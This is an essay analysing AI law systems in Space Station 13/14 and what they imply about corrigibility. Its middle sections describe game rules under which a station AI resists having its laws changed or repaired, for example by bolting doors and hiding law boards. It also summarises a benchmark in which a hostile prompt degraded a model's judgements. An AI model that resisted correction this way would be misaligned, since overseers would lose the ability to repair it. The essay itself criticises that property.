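Being the only crew member is even worse if a law requires harming the crew. BeeStation Wiki includes a joke lawset called Idiot's Antimov, which requires the AI to injure all humans and then names the person who uploaded it as the only human. Using an emag on a cyborg with an ion law requiring it to hurt crew would have the same effect.

On Starlight, a storm can give any silicon the laws of the Xenoborgs, hostile machines that protect a mothership and collect sentient brains to make more of themselves. None of those laws mentions crew. If the botanist then emagged the cyborg, it would know who its crew were and have to keep their orders secret, but no law would require it to obey those orders. He would have done better to ask the cyborg to state its laws before opening the panel.

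## A new lawset is loaded: replacing the laws and resisting replacement

Suppose the captain hears about the emagged cyborg and decides that the station AI needs harsher laws. He takes a law board, which holds a single law or a whole lawset, to the upload console. If he picks the board for Nutimov, the lawset about nuts and squirrels, the AI loses all three Crewsimov laws and gets five new ones. The cyborgs would probably keep their old laws, because Starlight Wiki lists the console as a way to change the AI's laws but not theirs.

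The console is in the AI's upload room, which in Space Station 13 is one of the best-guarded places on the station. According to BeeStation's *AI Upload*, the room holds both the consoles and the boards, and by default only the captain, the research director and the head of personnel can enter. Security may imprison an intruder permanently.

Goonstation's developers replaced the console. *AI Law Rack* (github_bot, 2022), a thread on the server's forum, describes a rack that starts with three modules, each holding one of Asimov's laws. Players can move the first law to fourth place, or pull out every module and leave the AI with no laws. Several players thought this made sabotage too easy. One worried that someone could run in and take the first two laws, and another pointed out that a commander could turn the AI against the crew just by swapping them.

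### The captain at the door

The AI has to try to stop the captain from changing its laws. The March 2025 Silicon Rules on the Space Station 14 Wiki forbid a silicon to request a law change or willingly allow one. The wiki's July 2025 guide to the station AI suggests bolting the upload room, redirecting power away from the console, or getting a cyborg to hide all the boards.

The captain can get around most of this. On Starlight, the AI can bolt a door only if the door has power and its AI wire is intact, so an engineer who cuts the wire in time can keep it unbolted. Hiding the boards is useless if the captain already has one. The AI can't electrify the door to keep him out, because Crewsimov forbids it to injure crew. It may not notice him, since it can't hear people who stay off the radio. BeeStation advises anyone resetting a corrupted AI to disable the cameras that can see the controls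 for the room's turrets.

The AI may also be unable to rely on the cyborg. The ban on law changes protects a silicon's own laws, and the captain's board would not change the cyborg's. If he orders the cyborg to hand over the boards, its second law seems to require it to obey, unless the new lawset would endanger the crew. Crewsimov gives the AI no special authority over cyborgs. On /tg/station, according to SS220's January 2025 copy of the policy, a cyborg linked to an AI must follow the AI's orders and interpretation of the laws, but the cyborg's own laws still come first.

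### Why even a repair breaks the rules

The official argument is that a silicon with a new lawset would no longer be following its old one, so letting the change happen is "a complete failure to follow your laws". The laws don't quite support this. Crewsimov has no law about its own replacement, and its second law would normally require the AI to open a door for the captain. The first law might justify keeping him out if he is carrying a Nutimov board, which lets the AI deal with anyone who threatens the crew "via any means necessary", but not if his board would protect the crew better than Crewsimov does.

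The Silicon Rules treat every change to the laws as a conflict with the current ones, so the AI's player doesn't have to work out whether a particular law board would be an improvement. The player may complain about the current laws, or hint at disliking them, but must still bolt the door if a sympathetic captain comes to replace them.

The same rule applies after someone has corrupted the AI. Suppose a traitor reached the console first and loaded Antimov, a Syndicate lawset that requires the AI to injure the crew. When the captain arrives with a Crewsimov board, the AI must resist him too, because the ban also covers restoring old laws. Crewsimov prevented the AI from hurting the traitor, but under Antimov it can electrify the door and must injure the captain anyway. These rules therefore make it easier to corrupt the AI than to repair it.

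The station AI lacks what AI researchers call corrigibility. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) proposes a way to build goals that accept changes "requested through designated channels". The station AI has such a channel, the upload console, but must keep people away from it.

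### Servers where the captain may come in

On /tg/station, the captain and the research director have a right to enter the upload room and the AI's core whenever the AI must follow their orders. The AI may bolt both places without a specific reason, and it decides whether anyone else may enter. It can refuse even the captain if it has probable cause to believe letting him in would lead to a violation of a higher law, for example if he has threatened to load laws that would kill people. Under Asimov's laws, the AI may not request a change to its own laws.

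Whether this allows a repair depends on how the AI was corrupted. If an ion storm has added a silly law about janitors, the AI still has to obey humans, so a human captain can order it to open the door and then reset its laws. If a traitor has made himself the only human, the AI no longer has to obey the captain, and the right to enter passes from the captain to the traitor, because /tg/station policy also gives access to whoever subverted the AI. Under Asimov's laws, a lizard captain has no right to enter even when the AI is uncorrupted, because he is not human.

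Under the policy, the crew also should not remove a silicon from the round if resetting its laws is a reasonable alternative, unless it is a malfunctioning AI, a type of antagonist that can ignore its laws. Without this rule, the person playing the AI might lose the rest of the shift because of someone else's law board.

NSV13 gives the AI's player more discretion. According to its guide, law changes "are not inherently evil", and the AI should strongly consider accepting one if the captain and the research director agree that it is necessary. The AI may still bolt its core and upload room for its own security.

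The Space Station 14 server Starlight has drafted something similar. Starlight Wiki's *Silicon SOP*, which is unfinished and not yet meant for use by players, would have silicons resist a law change only if it is unauthorised and their laws permit resistance. Every change would need a form signed by the captain and the research director. Loading laws without permission would count as sabotage, and whoever loaded them would be responsible for what the silicon did under them.

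### The lawsets on the other boards

Changing the lawset can change the kind of reasoning the AI's player has to do. The table compares six lawsets from the Space Station 14 Wiki's guide with having no laws.

| Lawset | Type | What the AI must do | Whose orders it must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimov | Inverted commands | "injure all crew members" | Nobody's |
| Corporate | A quantity to minimise | "Minimize expenses" and maximise potential revenue | Nobody's, unless refusing would cost money |
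| Paladin | Ideals | Be honest, merciful and fair, and protect the weak | Those with "just authority" |
| Robocop | Ideals | Serve public trust, protect the innocent, uphold the law | Nobody's, unless the ideals require it |
| NT Default | Ranked service | Protect the station, then serve crew by "rank and role" | The crew's, with senior people first |
| Overlord | Rule over the crew | Punish crew who meddle, fight or disobey | Nobody's; the crew must obey the AI |
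| None | Free agent | Whatever the player chooses | Nobody's |

Antimov is a poor choice for a traitor who wants the AI to serve him. The traitor has a job, so he counts as crew and the AI must injure him too. The AI may follow his orders only if they accord with its duty to cause injury, and nothing in its laws clearly requires it to follow even those. The third law requires the AI to destroy itself, but only when this would not conflict with the first two, so it must survive while there are still people to injure.

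Under Paladin or Overlord, the AI would handle the fight between the botanist and the chemist differently. Paladin requires it to "punish those who threaten" the weak, though with mercy, so it could hurt the botanist to save the chemist. Under Overlord, it must punish the botanist for attacking another crew member, and also the chemist if she disobeys its order to stand still. A captain who brings a new board to an Overlord AI is meddling in the affairs of silicons, which is also punishable.

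The differences also show up in ordinary requests. Suppose a passenger asks the AI to let him into engineering to take a spare toolbox. Under Crewsimov the AI should open the door, because he is crew and a toolbox is unlikely to hurt anyone. Three other lawsets lead to different answers:

- **Corporate:** The AI has to estimate whether the loss of the toolbox and the interruption to the engineers would cost more than the passenger's project is worth. It might ask what he is building.
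- **Robocop:** If Space Law treats taking the toolbox as theft, the AI should refuse. If he needs it to free someone trapped behind a broken door, protecting the innocent comes before upholding the law, and he can have it.
- **NT Default:** The AI should normally help him, but if the chief engineer objects, her instructions outrank his.

As of May 2026, Starlight starts its AI on NT Default but its cyborgs on Crewsimov, so they can disagree from the start of the shift. If the captain and a doctor give conflicting orders, the AI must put the captain's first, while a cyborg may follow whichever order came last. NT Default also has no absolute ban on injuring crew. Its first law requires the AI to protect the station "without unduly endangering its crew", which might allow it to electrify a door to keep a saboteur away from the reactor, while a cyborg on Crewsimov would have to try to prevent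 the shock.

Some of the stranger lawsets are easier to apply. Under Game Master, the AI rolls a twenty-sided die for every request and refuses if the result is below 12, which happens 55% of the time. The Space Station 14 Wiki's version also has a law that lets the AI cheat on the rolls to make the game more fun, but Starlight's does not.

Ideals such as Robocop's depend heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, found a related weakness in a language model, though they did not study Space Station 14. They had a model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write dilemmas based on them. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, on 51 dilemmas with 264 possible answers. Three people labelled the answers, and the main results cover the 189 on which all three agreed. The model had to judge whether each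 answer violated a written list of principles, or constitution. Under Asimov's Three Laws, its judgements matched the human labels 91.0% of the time, falling to 70.9% when a hostile prompt told it to reverse its understanding of good and bad. The single rule "Do what is best for humanity" also scored 91.0% normally, but only 44.4% with the hostile prompt. The constitution with the best average, 91.9%, contained 128 machine-written rules totalling about 309,000 characters. With no constitution the model scored 79.4% and 23.3%, but those figures aren't directly comparable because it had to judge whether each answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question. The test measured how well a model recognises violations, which is easier than obeying the laws during a fight.

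### The captain and his fox

Players of Space Station 13 have argued at length about what the Corporate lawset requires, although it looks more precise than an ideal. In an older version, the first three laws described the AI, the station and its equipment, and the crew, in that order, as expensive to replace. The fourth law required the AI to minimise expenses.

A player controlling a cyborg asked the AI about a hypothetical case in which the captain and his pet fox are both in danger and the cyborg can save only one. The player argued that the cyborg should save the fox, because the fox was station property and the law about property came before the law about crew. The AI disagreed, disconnected the cyborg from its control and had its laws changed to Crewsimov. An administrator saw nothing wrong with this. The cyborg then spent the last 10 to 20 minutes of the shift locked down, because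 the new roboticists didn't know how to release it.

Other players mostly sided with the AI. Law priority applies only when laws conflict, and "equipment is expensive" does not conflict with "crew are expensive". The first three laws were statements of fact, and only the fourth was an instruction. The cyborg therefore had to compare the actual costs, and a captain presumably costs more to replace than a fox. The player replied that if the order of the first three laws made no difference, there was little point in having them.

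The stronger objection was that the laws gave no prices, so an AI could decide that almost anything was the more expensive option. One player thought that if the captain and the fox cost the same, the order of the laws would favour the fox after all. The word "replace" was also a problem, because a dead fox costs nothing if nobody buys another, whereas someone will certainly replace the captain. If cloning him counted as replacing him, the AI might have to switch off the cloning machine to save money. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning made destroying the whole company the cheapest solution, because the company would then have no more expenses.

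Space Station 14's Corporate lawset avoids much of this. The first three laws are again statements, so their order still does not give the fox priority. The second law now counts "superfluous" damage to station assets as an expense, the third counts "unduly hindering or disrupting" the work of station personnel, and none of the three mentions replacement any more. If the fox dies because the cyborg was busy rescuing the captain, its death is hardly superfluous. The captain's death would disrupt his own work and probably that of others. The AI must also maximise potential revenue, which gives it a reason not to destroy the company.

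So the captain should survive, but only because he is useful. The new wording does not count a crew member's death as an expense in itself, so a captain who spent every shift in the bar would have a weaker claim to protection. The lawset still gives no prices, so it doesn't settle whether to save one passenger or two expensive cyborgs.

NT Default is riskier for the captain. Its first law requires the AI to protect the station's assets, and it outranks the laws about serving the crew and keeping them safe. If the fox is an asset, the AI must protect it unless this would unduly endanger someone. Most players would probably say that leaving the captain to die unduly endangers him. But a player who thinks the AI endangers people only by creating a danger, not by failing to rescue them from one, could defend saving the fox instead.

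### An AI with no laws

One participant in the fox argument pointed out that a Corporate AI without its fourth law would effectively have no laws, because the other three don't require it to do anything. Servers differ on whether that makes it free. On /tg/station, a silicon may consider itself purged when none of its laws restricts its freedom or controls its behaviour, and may then act like an antagonist. The three remaining Corporate laws are only statements about expenses, so they would probably meet that test. Space Station 14's rules make a silicon a free agent only if it has no laws, so on a literal reading an AI with three useless laws is still bound by them.

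The distinction also affects whether anyone can repair the AI. In Space Station 14, only a silicon with no laws may willingly accept new ones. If the captain arrives with a Crewsimov board, a lawless AI may open the door for him or refuse, but the AI with three laws about expenses must keep him out.
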